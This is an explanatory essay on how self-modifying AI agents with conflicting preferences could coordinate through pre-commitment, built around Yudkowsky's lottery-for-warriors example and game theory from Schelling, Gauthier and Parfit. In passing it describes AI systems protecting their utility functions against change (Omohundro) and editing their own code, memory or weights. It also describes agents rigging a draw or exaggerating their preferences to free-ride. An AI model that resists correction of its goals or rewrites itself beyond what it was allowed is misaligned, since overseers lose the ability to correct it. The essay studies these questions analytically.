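# How self-modifying AI agents with conflicting preferences can coordinate by committing in advance

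## Why agents can all want an outcome that none will help to bring about

Pre-commitment means binding oneself to a future action, so that one takes it even if one would by then prefer not to. People pre-commit with contracts, deposits and public vows. An AI agent, a program that chooses actions to pursue goals, may have a more direct method called self-modification. If it can change its own code, it can change how it will choose later. In principle, a group of agents with conflicting preferences could use self-modification to reach an outcome that they all want but that requires some of them to make a sacrifice. In 2009, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a community of AIs that rewrite themselves and then draw lots to decide who will fight.

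Game theory studies the problem behind such examples, which is older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, including outcomes that none of the agents intended. A game has players, actions each player can take, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player likes the result. Players need not be selfish. A charity's payoff, for example, can depend entirely on the good done to other people.

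### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Even charities can fail to bring about an outcome that they both prefer. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both funds get 2 units of value from every dollar that anyone spends against global warming. Fund 1 gets 3 units from each dollar it spends cleaning the streets of Town 1, and Fund 2 gets 3 from each dollar it spends in Town 2. Suppose that neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets and the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

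These payoffs fall in the same order as those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of failed cooperation. Here it is with smaller numbers, Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 2 can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An outcome that allows no such improvement is Pareto optimal. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium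 in this game and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal.

Talking does not help, because both players already know everything in the table. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that each still does better by defecting, whatever the other says or intends. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, splits the incentive to defect in two. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (here 4 − 3), and "fear" is what it avoids losing by defecting against a defector (here 1 − 0). Some games contain only fear. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so a player who trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who trusts the other to cooperate still has just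 as much to gain by defecting.

The problem gets worse with more agents. Suppose each of ten agents can contribute 5 units to produce something worth 1 unit to every member of the group. If all ten contribute, each ends up with 10 − 5 = 5, and if none do, each has 0. But an agent that keeps its 5 units loses only the 1 unit its contribution would have brought it, so it comes out 4 ahead whatever the other nine do. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding. Overfishing and pollution have roughly this form. In the slides *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed both, along with war, among the conflicts between groups and their members.

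The conflict of interest behind such a failure can be slight. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level. They split the bonus if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other agent then does better by undercutting it, and this continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. With a finer scale, the result is the same even if the bonus is tiny compared with the quality at stake.

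### Three kinds of divergence

In the simplest kind of conflict, the agents want the same outcome and agree on what it requires, but each wants somebody else to provide it. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two neighbours who would like a scout troop. Running it takes 10 hours a week, each neighbour thinks a troop is worth 8 hours of his time, and one man must do the whole job. The troop is worth 16 hours to the pair, but whoever volunteers loses 2. If the other neighbour repays him with 5 hours of gardening, each gains 3 hours. If they draw lots instead, each can expect to gain 3 hours on average, but the man who loses the draw faces a job he would rather refuse. Schelling contrasts this with a $1,000 drainage ditch worth $800 to each of two homeowners, where we expect a deal because they can split the bill.

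Agents may also weigh the sacrifice differently. Schelling describes two people, A and B, and two possible projects. Each project takes 3 units of value from whoever carries it out and gives 2 to A and 4 to B. A will never do either alone. B will do both, for a net gain of 2, while A gains 4 by doing nothing. If B can tie the projects together and convince A that it will do neither unless A does one, A agrees. A's net gain then falls to 1 and B's rises to 5, so the total is 6 either way. There is no special reason to settle this with an equal lottery, because agents who face equal risks may not bear equal burdens. Dafoe and colleagues describe the same problem in pandemic preparation, where countries differ in the harm they expect and in what they can afford.

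Finally, agents may want different collective plans. Suppose two agents both prefer either of two agreements to no deal, but disagree about which is better. In Schelling's version of this game, whoever commits to a plan first gets it, because the other can then only accept it or get no deal. The ability to commit, which can help agents cooperate, therefore also lets one agent impose its preferred plan on the other. If both commit at once to incompatible plans, they get no deal.

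### Gaining by giving up options

A person can gain by losing a choice because, as Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagines a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this value and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller, who can see the bet, must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could get around this by paying the third party to release the buyer from the bet.

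The bet only moves money from one party to the other, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a commitment can make both players better off. The form of the commitment matters. If Player 1 commits to cooperating no matter what, Player 2 defects and gets 4, leaving Player 1 with 0. Player 1 could instead make a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if others commit or act in a stated way. If Player 1 commits to cooperating if Player 2 does and defecting otherwise, Player 2 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues note that a single agent usually finds a conditional commitment much harder to construct, probably because it must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. One way to make such a commitment is to use programs that read each other's code.

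Agents can also take turns giving up options, as countries do when they disarm. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process in which each player removes one of its possible actions, and the other verifies this before removing one of its own. The order matters because a player will stop as soon as it would gain by stopping. In some games no sequence works, and determining whether a given game has one that does is computationally hard in general.

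### Promises, contracts and changed dispositions

A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table. It is credible when the promiser would lose something by breaking it, usually future dealings. Suppose the two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, each round counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and both follow the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each. A player that defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is ⅓ or more, which is not a demanding condition. This is the first explanation many game theorists consider when they see people cooperate, but it requires later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld remark that a nuclear war is fought only once, and an agent that has to give up its own existence has no later rounds in which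 it could be punished for breaking a promise.

An enforced contract changes the payoffs. If a court fines every defector 2, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 instead of 4, defecting against a defector brings −1 instead of 1, and cooperation becomes the better choice in both cases. Schelling compares this with the legal "right" of corporations to be sued, since a firm that creditors could not sue would find it hard to borrow. The contract leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so it works only if the court can see what the agent did and the penalty outweighs what the agent gives up by complying. A court could not enforce the sale of a vote in a secret ballot, for example, because it could not see how the seller voted. Dafoe and colleagues call a penalty a "soft" commitment device, while a "hard" one removes the option altogether, as when an invading army burns its boats so that it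 cannot retreat.

Changing an agent's disposition leaves the outside consequences of each action the same but changes how the agent responds to them. The agent might come to value keeping its agreements as an end in itself, or follow a fixed rule when it has to act. Schelling touched on this when he asked how someone could make a believable threat when carrying it out would hurt him. He wrote that one might pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage, but that this option is probably most open to people who really are vengeful. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits a 1990 work by Raub with applying the idea to cooperation. In Raub's work, players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma do better by adapting their preferences, though people can seldom do this at will.

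### What self-modification adds

A program might be able to change its own dispositions. Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) defines a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. The main conclusion of his early work seems to count against changing dispositions. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that most such systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that encode their goals, because a later self with other goals would serve the present ones badly. But Omohundro allowed exceptions, including one for conflicts between agents that his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) credits to Carl Shulman. A system may add to its utility function a term that values retribution against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms itself, and then reveal the new function to its opponent.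 This makes the threat credible, because the system would now want to carry it out.

The same move could support a promise. Schelling's house buyer still wants the house at $17,000, and only the bet stops him, so the seller has a reason to approach the third party. An agent that rewrites itself changes its rule for choosing before it meets the temptation, and the new rule makes it carry out the bargain its earlier version weighed. This commitment needs no third party who could be paid off and no penalty larger than the sacrifice.

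Such a rewrite need not change the agent's goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) distinguishes changes to an agent's utility function, which represents what it values, from changes to its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The paper argues that self-modification is harmless to the agent's current goals only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the resulting future by its current utility function. Such an agent would rewrite itself as part of a group agreement when its current goals favour the whole bargain, including the possibility that it will be the one that has to make a sacrifice.

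Omohundro pictured a system with an explicit utility function that it could inspect and edit. Today's agents have no such component. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a foundation model (a large neural network, typically a language model) and a surrounding scaffold of instructions, memory, tools and control logic. So "modifying its own code" can mean revising the instructions the agent will later read, saving notes to its memory, writing a new tool, or editing the program that runs it. The coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) modify their own source code, and an edit can persist in later descendants. The most far-reaching change is to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats weight updates as the main way an agent could in principle alter its own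 values, and advises developers to keep them out of production systems.

Some of these layers are better places to put a commitment than others. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that information can sit in an agent's memory without affecting what the agent does until something brings it back into use. A commitment in a memory file therefore binds only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment and the model then treats it as an instruction. Ren and colleagues add that changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. This is convenient for ordinary self-improvement, but it is a problem for an agent trying to bind itself, because the parts it can rewrite most easily are also the easiest to change back.

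## Rewriting oneself before a lottery for warriors

Yudkowsky's example assumes that an AI can rewrite itself reliably. It takes up three sentences of *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, his April 2009 post on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning. He imagines a community of self-modifying AIs that would, as a group, rather fight than surrender, though each would rather be a civilian than a fighter. They could choose their warriors by a lottery that none of them can predict. Before the draw, every AI changes its own code so that, if chosen, it will fight in whatever way serves the community best, "even if it means calmly marching into their own death".

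The rest of the post is about people. A country of "rationalists", who use probability theory and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty), faces invasion by Barbarians who know nothing of either. Yudkowsky argues against the view that the rationalists are bound to lose. On that view, the Barbarians fight without hesitation because they expect a reward in the afterlife, and they burn shirkers at the stake. Each rationalist sees nothing to gain from dying in battle and hopes that somebody else will do it. Civilians each keep their sausage because they reason that one sausage won't decide the war. This is ordinary free-riding, but here it would lose them the whole country.

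Yudkowsky wrote that he could not in good conscience recommend rationality to the public if rationalists were doomed to lose every war. He argues that rational agents can coordinate on a group project whenever they expect to do better with it than without it. A society of agents that reason as he recommends, and know this about each other, "will end up at Pareto optima instead of Nash equilibria". Self-modifying AIs are the simplest example, since they can write a decision into their own code. He adds that agents with a suitable decision theory would fight without rewriting themselves.

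He gives no payoffs and no proof, and the scheme works for some payoffs and not for others.

### One hundred agents and thirty fighters

Suppose the community has 100 agents and needs 30 fighters to win. Every agent has the same preferences:

| Outcome for the agent | Value |
|---|---|
| Civilian after a victory | 100 |
| Fighter in a victory | 20 |
| Anyone after a surrender | 50 |

The 20 is an average. Perhaps 10 of the 30 fighters die, an outcome they value at 0, and the other 20 return to lives they value at 30.

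Before the draw, each agent has a 70% chance of staying a civilian and a 30% chance of fighting. The plan's expected value to each agent is therefore 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, compared with 50 for surrender. All 100 agents prefer the plan at this point, so it is a Pareto improvement over surrender.

After the draw, 70 agents expect a payoff of 100 and 30 expect 20. If one of those 30 agents deserts and the army fails without it, the community surrenders and the deserter gets 50. If the others win anyway, it gets 100. Both are better than 20, so it prefers to desert, even though it favoured the plan earlier. Its preferences haven't changed, but its chance of having to fight has risen from 30% before the draw (*ex ante*) to 100% after it (*ex post*). All the agents can predict this, so a lottery without commitment raises no army and everyone gets 50, which is 26 less than each could expect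 if they were able to bind themselves.

If a share *p* of the agents must fight, the plan's expected value to each agent is 100 − 80*p*, which beats surrender only when *p* is below 0.625. With 62 fighters the plan is worth 50.4 to each agent, and with 63 it is worth 49.6. A community that needs 63 fighters should therefore surrender, judging by its members' own standards before the lottery decides who fights.

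An army of exactly 30 loses if one fighter deserts, so the community might draw 35 names to be safe. The extra names lower the value of the plan to 72. They also make desertion more tempting, because the army still wins without one fighter, so a lone deserter gains 80 rather than 30.

The agents would not need to rewrite themselves if they cared about each other as much as about themselves. A commenter on *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* objected that rationalists could simply be altruists, in which case the best fighters would go to war without a lottery or any threat. The commenter is right, because victory is worth 7,600 to the community in total and surrender is worth 5,000, so an agent that maximised the total would fight without binding itself first. The rewrite is for agents that have separate interests and want to win without giving them up.

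Another commenter told a wartime story with the same structure, from Steven Pinker's book *How the Mind Works*. Bomber crews flying against Japan had a one-in-four chance of survival. Someone worked out that a plane could carry twice the bombs if it left behind the fuel for the return trip, so half as many planes could do the job. If the crews drew straws, half would fly to certain death and the other half would live, which would double everyone's chance of survival before the draw. The crews never did it, partly, the commenter thought, because they suspected the losers would back out.

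The psychologist Anatol Rapoport used the story to illustrate a paradox but could not verify it, and other commenters found a flaw in the arithmetic. The one-in-four chance of survival applied to a full quota of missions. A one-way flight replaces two ordinary flights and always loses its crew, so it saves lives only if an ordinary flight loses its crew more than half the time. Since a quarter of the crews survived a quota of several missions, the risk on each flight must have been lower than that. The crews had good reason to refuse the plan before the draw as well as after it.

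### What each part of the scheme does

The AIs rewrite themselves before the draw because that is the only time when all of them want to. Once the names are out, 70 agents would be delighted to see the fighters bind themselves, and the 30 fighters would each lose at least 30 by doing it. (An agent may also hope to skip the rewrite while the others go ahead, which is a separate temptation.)

The draw has to be unpredictable for the same reason, since an agent that can foresee the result is in the same position as one that has seen it. Even a rough forecast can make some agents reject the plan. Suppose the agents learn that 27 of the 30 fighters will come from a certain group of 40. Each member of that group now has a 67.5% chance of fighting, so the plan is worth 46 to it, and it prefers surrender. The other 60 agents each have a 5% chance of fighting and value the plan at 96. All 100 agents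 would have signed the agreement before the forecast, but these 40 no longer would, even though nobody yet knows exactly who will fight.

The organiser could also rig the draw. An agent that runs it and secretly leaves itself out gets 100 instead of 76, so every agent would like to be the organiser. The others would struggle to notice, because their odds rise only from 30% to 30.3%. One remedy is for each agent to submit a sealed random number. Once all the numbers are in, the agents open them and use the sum to pick the names. The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one agent honestly picks its number at random. The last agent to open its number could still look at the others and refuse to reveal its own, so the new code should also commit each agent to taking full part in the draw.

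The new code also has to govern how the agent fights. An agent that has promised only to turn up can hang back, aim badly or seek safer duties. Suppose a half-hearted fighter gets 40 instead of 20, but the community needs twice as many of them. With 60 half-hearted fighters, the plan is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 to each agent, compared with 76 at full effort. All the agents would therefore choose full effort before the draw, even though those picked to fight would then prefer half effort. This is why Yudkowsky's AIs commit to fighting in the most efficient way for the community.

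The commitment must also hold when fighters are marching to their deaths. They will usually get more bad news after the draw. When the commander picks the 10 fighters for a mission from which nobody returns, their prospects fall from 20 to 0, and desertion becomes more attractive than it was on the day of the draw. A commitment just strong enough to get them into the army would fail at that point. Nobody can list every such moment in advance, so the code can't be a simple script. The fighter must keep reasoning about what to do, but with the community's interest as its goal instead of its own.

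The agreement should also settle when the commitment ends. One commenter on *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* went much further than Yudkowsky and was willing to turn the chosen soldiers into barbarians with brainwashing, drugs or implants, if that was the most effective way to win. The commenter also wanted the agreement to include some way of pacifying this army after the war. Software agents would have a similar problem. A community that rewrites 30 members for war needs them to change back after it wins, and it should arrange this before they become its best-armed members.

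### When the agents differ

So far every agent has minded fighting equally. Suppose instead that one agent values fighting at −200. An equal lottery is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10 to it, so it prefers surrender at 50 and refuses to take part. If it fights with probability *p*, the plan is worth 100 − 300*p* to it, so it would accept any *p* up to 1 in 6.

The others can afford to let it have those odds. They now have to supply 29.83 fighters on average instead of 29.7, so their own odds rise from 30% to about 30.1%, and each of them loses roughly 0.1. Together they give up about 11 compared with an equal lottery that the reluctant agent somehow joined, while that agent gains 40. The concession gets expensive when many agents need it:

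| Agents that value fighting at −200 | Odds for each of the others | Value of the plan to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 76.0 |
| 1 | 30.1% | 75.9 |
| 10 | 31.5% | 74.8 |
| 40 | 38.9% | 68.9 |
| 70 | 61.1% | 51.1 |
| 71 | 62.6% | 49.9 |

With 71 reluctant agents, no set of odds satisfies everyone, and the plan fails.

Agents' own reports are a poor source for the weights, because agents can free-ride by exaggerating their dislike of fighting instead of by refusing to fight. An ordinary agent that falsely claims to value fighting at −200 cuts its chance of having to fight to 1 in 6 and raises its expected value from 76 to almost 87. Claiming −900 could cut that chance to 5%. Any one lie harms the others very little, and every agent has the same reason to lie. If 71 of them claim −200, the community surrenders, although all 100 would have been content with an equal lottery.

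In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser study how to assign people efficiently to a limited number of places when nobody else knows their preferences. Their examples include assigning legislators to committees and students to dormitories. Most agents want to avoid a place in an army, but the organiser still has to find out how much each one minds. An equal lottery ignores preferences, so agents gain nothing by lying about them. A community might accept some unfairness to its most reluctant members for that reason.

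Agents can also differ in how well they fight. One commenter called the lottery a "laughably bad heuristic", because an enemy army of the young, strong and healthy would slaughter one picked at random. Weighting the draw towards the fittest, the commenter argued, would turn it into the kind of draft that Yudkowsky rejects. Yudkowsky agreed that the case was more complex. If the agents knew that the organiser was fair, or could verify that the rules were, they could all know that they were taking an equal risk. But he wasn't sure what should count as equal. Everyone might face the same risk of being recruited as a teenager, and he asked whether being recruited for having the right genes for combat was the same sort of thing.

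An example supports his doubt. Suppose 50 of the agents are strong and the other 50 are weak, each worth half a strong one in battle. An equal lottery now needs 40 fighters, and the plan is worth 68 to every agent. If the community drafts only strong agents, it needs just 30. The weak agents then get 100 for certain, and the strong ones, who each have a 60% chance of being drafted, get 52. The average is 76, so agents that did not yet know whether they were strong would all choose to draft the strong. Agents that already know will disagree. The strong ones still prefer this plan to surrender, but only by 2, and they would much rather have the equal lottery. "Before the draw" is therefore less definite than it sounds, because an AI that has read its own specifications already knows whether it is strong.

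### Paying the fighters instead

Several commenters wondered why the community could not just pay its soldiers. An auction would set the wage, and the soldiers would select themselves. This works in the original example if payoffs can pass freely between agents. Each of the 70 civilians gives up 24 and each of the 30 fighters receives 56, so everyone has 76 and no fighter envies a civilian.

Other commenters objected that a person who expects to die will not fight for any sum, and that if the whole country owes its soldiers an enormous debt, the survivors may agree after the war that the debt is silly and cancel it. Pay would thus replace the soldiers' temptation to run with the civilians' temptation not to pay, so the civilians would have to bind themselves instead. Self-modifying civilians could do this by writing the payment into their own code, but that would not solve the problem of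 paying the dead. An agent that cares about something outside itself could accept other kinds of payment, such as work on a project it wants finished.

The lottery might still be needed even if pay were reliable. The economist Theodore Bergstrom's *Soldiers of Fortune* (1986) shows that if workers have identical wealth, abilities and preferences, a draft lottery is Pareto superior to a volunteer army. A volunteer army has to pay soldiers enough to make them as content as civilians. With a lottery, the community can set soldiers' pay so that an extra dollar does equal good in either job, which can mean a lower wage. Bergstrom also shows that if being a civilian is a "normal good", something people want more of as they get richer, then under the best pay schedule people hope not to be drafted. So a community that could fully compensate its fighters may still prefer, before the draw, not to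 do so. Its fighters then want to leave, and it needs a commitment to keep them.

The result depends on the workers being alike. When they differ, a volunteer army has an advantage over a lottery because the people who mind fighting least sign up, and nobody needs to ask how much each person dislikes it.

### The version for human beings

People cannot rewrite their code, and Yudkowsky did not think they would usually need to. *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* describes the true Prisoner's Dilemma as incredibly rare in real life, where people have reputations to protect, mostly care somewhat about others, and can set up incentives. He expected a community of human rationalists to produce enough volunteers, as long as its schools did not teach children that rational people defect. He thought children should learn instead that if everyone individually decides not to be a soldier, they are choosing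 to let the Barbarians win.

If too few people volunteer, the community can hold a lottery. In case the people picked are not moved by the thought that they would have committed themselves beforehand, the community can agree in advance to give them drugs for courage and to shoot them if they run. Yudkowsky argues that everyone could accept this, knowing the lottery might pick them, because it is "the general policy that gives us the highest expectation of survival".

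In the example, an agent that votes for the penalty is voting for an expected payoff of 76 for itself. But the penalty deters desertion only if it is very likely. Suppose a deserter gets 100 if it escapes and 0 if the guards shoot it. Fighting is worth 20, so deserting is still the better choice unless the guards catch more than 80% of deserters. The guards must also be willing to shoot, another unpleasant job that each agent would rather leave to somebody else. With a reliable rewrite, the agents would need no guards and no deserters would be shot, which is most of what self-modification adds to the human scheme.

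The same reasoning could excuse almost any conscription, but Yudkowsky said he was not endorsing the draft as governments practise it. "Drafts are a tool of kings playing games in need of toy soldiers", he wrote, and he thought the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid serving in Vietnam were right. In his lottery, the people at risk are trying to reach an outcome that they themselves prefer. If a ruler wants a war that his subjects could avoid and still have 90 each, a draft worth 76 makes every one of them worse off in expectation. A draftee who runs from that war has broken no agreement, since he would have rejected the plan even before the draw.

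Some commenters thought this distinction would not hold in a real state. One, who valued individual liberty above the collective, pointed out that the lottery would become compulsory after the first generation unless the country exiled everyone who came of age and declined to join. The reply was that perfect rationalists would all reach the same decision, so the country could respect everyone's freedom and still see 100% compliance. This answers the objection only for the imaginary country. It does not help someone who would have refused. It is also awkward for AIs, because a community of programs can create new members with the commitment already in their code, and those members would never have had a chance to consider the plan before the draw.

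Another commenter asked who decides that the Barbarians are really coming, since governments exaggerate threats to gain power and even a society of rationalists would have human leaders. The case for the lottery assumes that surrender is worth 50. If surrender is really worth 80, the lottery plan, at 76, is worse than surrendering, but a leader who wants the war has an incentive to say 50. Agents that have bound themselves to fight because of a false estimate will fight just as hard as if it had been true.

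Another commenter defended Yudkowsky but thought he conceded too much. The commenter argued that the draft had worked remarkably well in the Second World War, when the threat was real, and that reasonable people would see that risking combat is better than letting their society collapse. But that comparison holds only for someone whose own desertion would cause the collapse, and one soldier among millions can run away and expect the army to fight on.

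### Groups that are clever enough to desert

The most substantial objection to *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* came from a commenter who agreed that a community of perfect reasoners would beat the Barbarians but doubted that this helped anyone else. The commenter argued that a society's fighting ability might fall as it became more rational and recover only near perfect rationality, so even the most rational existing societies could still be in the dip. With everything else equal, the commenter wrote, a country with the values and rationality of 21st-century Harvard would probably lose to one with those of 13th-century Mongolia.

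LessWrong's entry *Valley of Bad Rationality* defines this dip as the period in which a person who has begun to learn about rationality appears to be worse off than before. Yudkowsky had conceded the general point ten days earlier in *Incremental Progress and the Valley*. He wrote that the theorems showing probability theory and decision theory to be optimal apply only to their perfect forms. He added that no theorem guarantees that a flawed reasoner does better with each step towards the ideal, because the claim is false.

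The 100 agents show how a group could fall into the valley. Agents that obey any order will fight when the lottery picks them, and each can expect 76. Somewhat cleverer agents notice that a selected fighter does better by deserting. They cannot bind themselves to fight, so they surrender and get 50. Agents that can also rewrite themselves can again expect 76, which only matches the obedient agents in this war but beats them in others. If victory takes 70 fighters, the plan is worth 44, so the self-rewriting agents will surrender and get 50, while the obedient agents will still fight.

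According to one reply to the objection, the valley is plausible but far from obvious. More rational societies have better science and stronger economies, and a democracy can arm working-class soldiers, whereas an aristocracy had to fear arming its peasants. The reply's proposed mechanism for the valley is that a little extra rationality can move people away from customs that work for reasons they don't understand, while much more lets them see what the customs were for and solve the coordination problems that block something better.

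There is little evidence either way. One commenter proposed Athens's defeat by Sparta, which had about a third of Athens's population, as the best data point, but conceded when questioned that it was not a very good one. In *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, Yudkowsky is optimistic because, in his experience, further effort eventually brings results. But he says he had concentrated on answering confusing questions, and he lists coordinating groups among the skills he had not worked on. His experience is therefore least informative about the skill the rationalists would need against the Barbarians.

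### When a committed fighter should disobey

An army needs its members to act together, so a commitment to fight usually includes a commitment to follow somebody's orders. Yudkowsky holds that rational soldiers would use a better method of group decision if they had one, but that without a proven alternative they would commit to obeying a captain, even against their own inclinations. He considers it an important question whether small groups can find a method that works better than having a leader. The more the members trust the method, the less they need penalties to hold them together.

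*Bayesians vs. Barbarians* sets no limit to this obedience, but commenters on the post tried to find one. One suggested that a soldier should obey an immoral order unless losing the battle, or the war, would be preferable to carrying it out. The same commenter was stumped by orders that are merely stupid, which get soldiers killed and achieve nothing. Perhaps soldiers should obey even those, if such orders are rare enough and sensible orders often look stupid from the trenches. Another commenter proposed that soldiers should disobey when everyone following orders would lead to a worse result than everyone doing as they please.

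Applied to the 100 agents, that last rule protects a great deal of bad leadership. If everyone does as it pleases, the community surrenders and each agent gets 50. A competent captain wins with 30 fighters, for a value of 76. A captain who needs 50 fighters to win the same war lowers the value to 60, but the fighters must still obey. They may disobey only if the captain needs 63 or more fighters, because the value is then lower than it would be with no army.

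It also leaves out the civilians' own interests. Suppose that halfway through the war, the enemy offers terms that would leave everyone with 90. Before the draw, all 100 agents would have preferred this to a plan worth 76. After the draw, the 70 civilians expect 100 if the war continues, so they have reason to reject the offer, and they can outvote the 30 fighters. If the fighters have bound themselves to obey the majority, a lottery that was fair to everyone leaves them fighting on for 20 each so that each civilian can get an extra 10.

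The agents could avoid this by committing to the standard that made them accept the plan, which is what all of them would have wanted before anyone knew who would fight, rather than to a captain or a vote. A fighter following that standard would lay down its arms when the enemy made its offer. The civilians need the same commitment, because otherwise they would have strong reason to hide the offer from the fighters.

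A fighter that may judge for itself has a motive to misjudge, because it gains at least 30 by getting out of the war. It will be quick to conclude that an order is immoral or that the battle is already lost. One commenter observed that soldiers need a right to refuse some orders and also a reason not to abuse it. The commenter compared this to a strict law against torture, under which someone convinced that only torture will prevent a catastrophe can still break the law but must expect to go to prison. The agents could penalize disobedience in the same way. If a fighter that refused an order always ended up with 20, the same as if it had fought, it would have no selfish reason to refuse, but it could still refuse an order that would harm everyone else.

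## Whether a rational agent needs to rewrite itself at all

After describing the AIs that rewrite themselves, Yudkowsky says in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* that a "reflectively consistent decision theory works the same way, only without the self-modification". A decision theory is a rule for choosing based on beliefs and goals. It is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would see no reason to switch to any other rule, even if it could. If Yudkowsky is right, good reasoning is enough to make the 30 agents that lose the draw go to war, and only agents that reason badly need to rewrite themselves.

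The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes problems in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns, but the series serves them badly. One example is a woman who plans to save for retirement but spends the money every time, because a treat looks better than her pension once the treat is close enough. The drafted AI is a harder case because its preferences stay the same and only its information changes, so more willpower would not help.

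### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier worked for years on the same question about people. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he grants that an egoist in a Prisoner's Dilemma makes no mistake in any single choice, since defecting gets him more whatever the other player does. The egoist's mistake is to be someone who always chooses this way, because others can predict this and will defect too. A conditional cooperator, who cooperates when she expects cooperation and defects when she doesn't, gets 3 with a partner like herself, while two egoists get 1 each. An egoist who could pick his own disposition would therefore pick hers, which Gauthier calls "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

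Gauthier imagines a person who knows she will face just one such situation in her life, so reputation plays no part in the argument. She still does better as a conditional cooperator, as long as she and her partner can read each other's dispositions.

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma determine how reliably conditional cooperators must recognise each other to do better than egoists. Suppose a share *r* of the population are conditional cooperators and the rest are egoists. Two cooperators recognise each other with probability *p* and otherwise both defect, and a cooperator mistakes an egoist for another cooperator with probability *q*. Mutual defection gives each player 1. A cooperator gains 2 when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses 1 when an egoist fools her, so she expects 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. An egoist gains 3 by fooling a cooperator, so he expects 1 +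 3*rq*. The cooperator does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). This means *p* must be more than twice *q* when half the population are cooperators, and more than six times *q* when only a tenth are.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, calls the cooperator a "constrained maximizer" and attaches the same conditions, that there be enough constrained maximizers and that they be reasonably good at telling each other from "straightforward maximizers". He then claims that a constrained maximizer's choices are rational as well as its disposition, which Yudkowsky's remark also assumes. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes the result as a justification of *voluntary* compliance. Gauthier's agent could defect and sees that it would gain by defecting, but has reason not to, whereas an AI that has rewritten itself may have no option but to comply.

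Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that the argument may work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation above has this limit because it takes *r* as given. If everyone else is choosing a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on what they expect of one another.

### A good disposition can lead to a bad act

Derek Parfit accepted that being trustworthy might benefit an agent but denied that this makes every trustworthy act rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second man's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and he has good reason to expect this to work. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens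 to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire, the second man should keep the coconut even though he will die.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. According to Parfit, he later retreated to the weaker view that it is rational to act on a disposition only while one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. On this view, the islander can rationally hand over the coconut.

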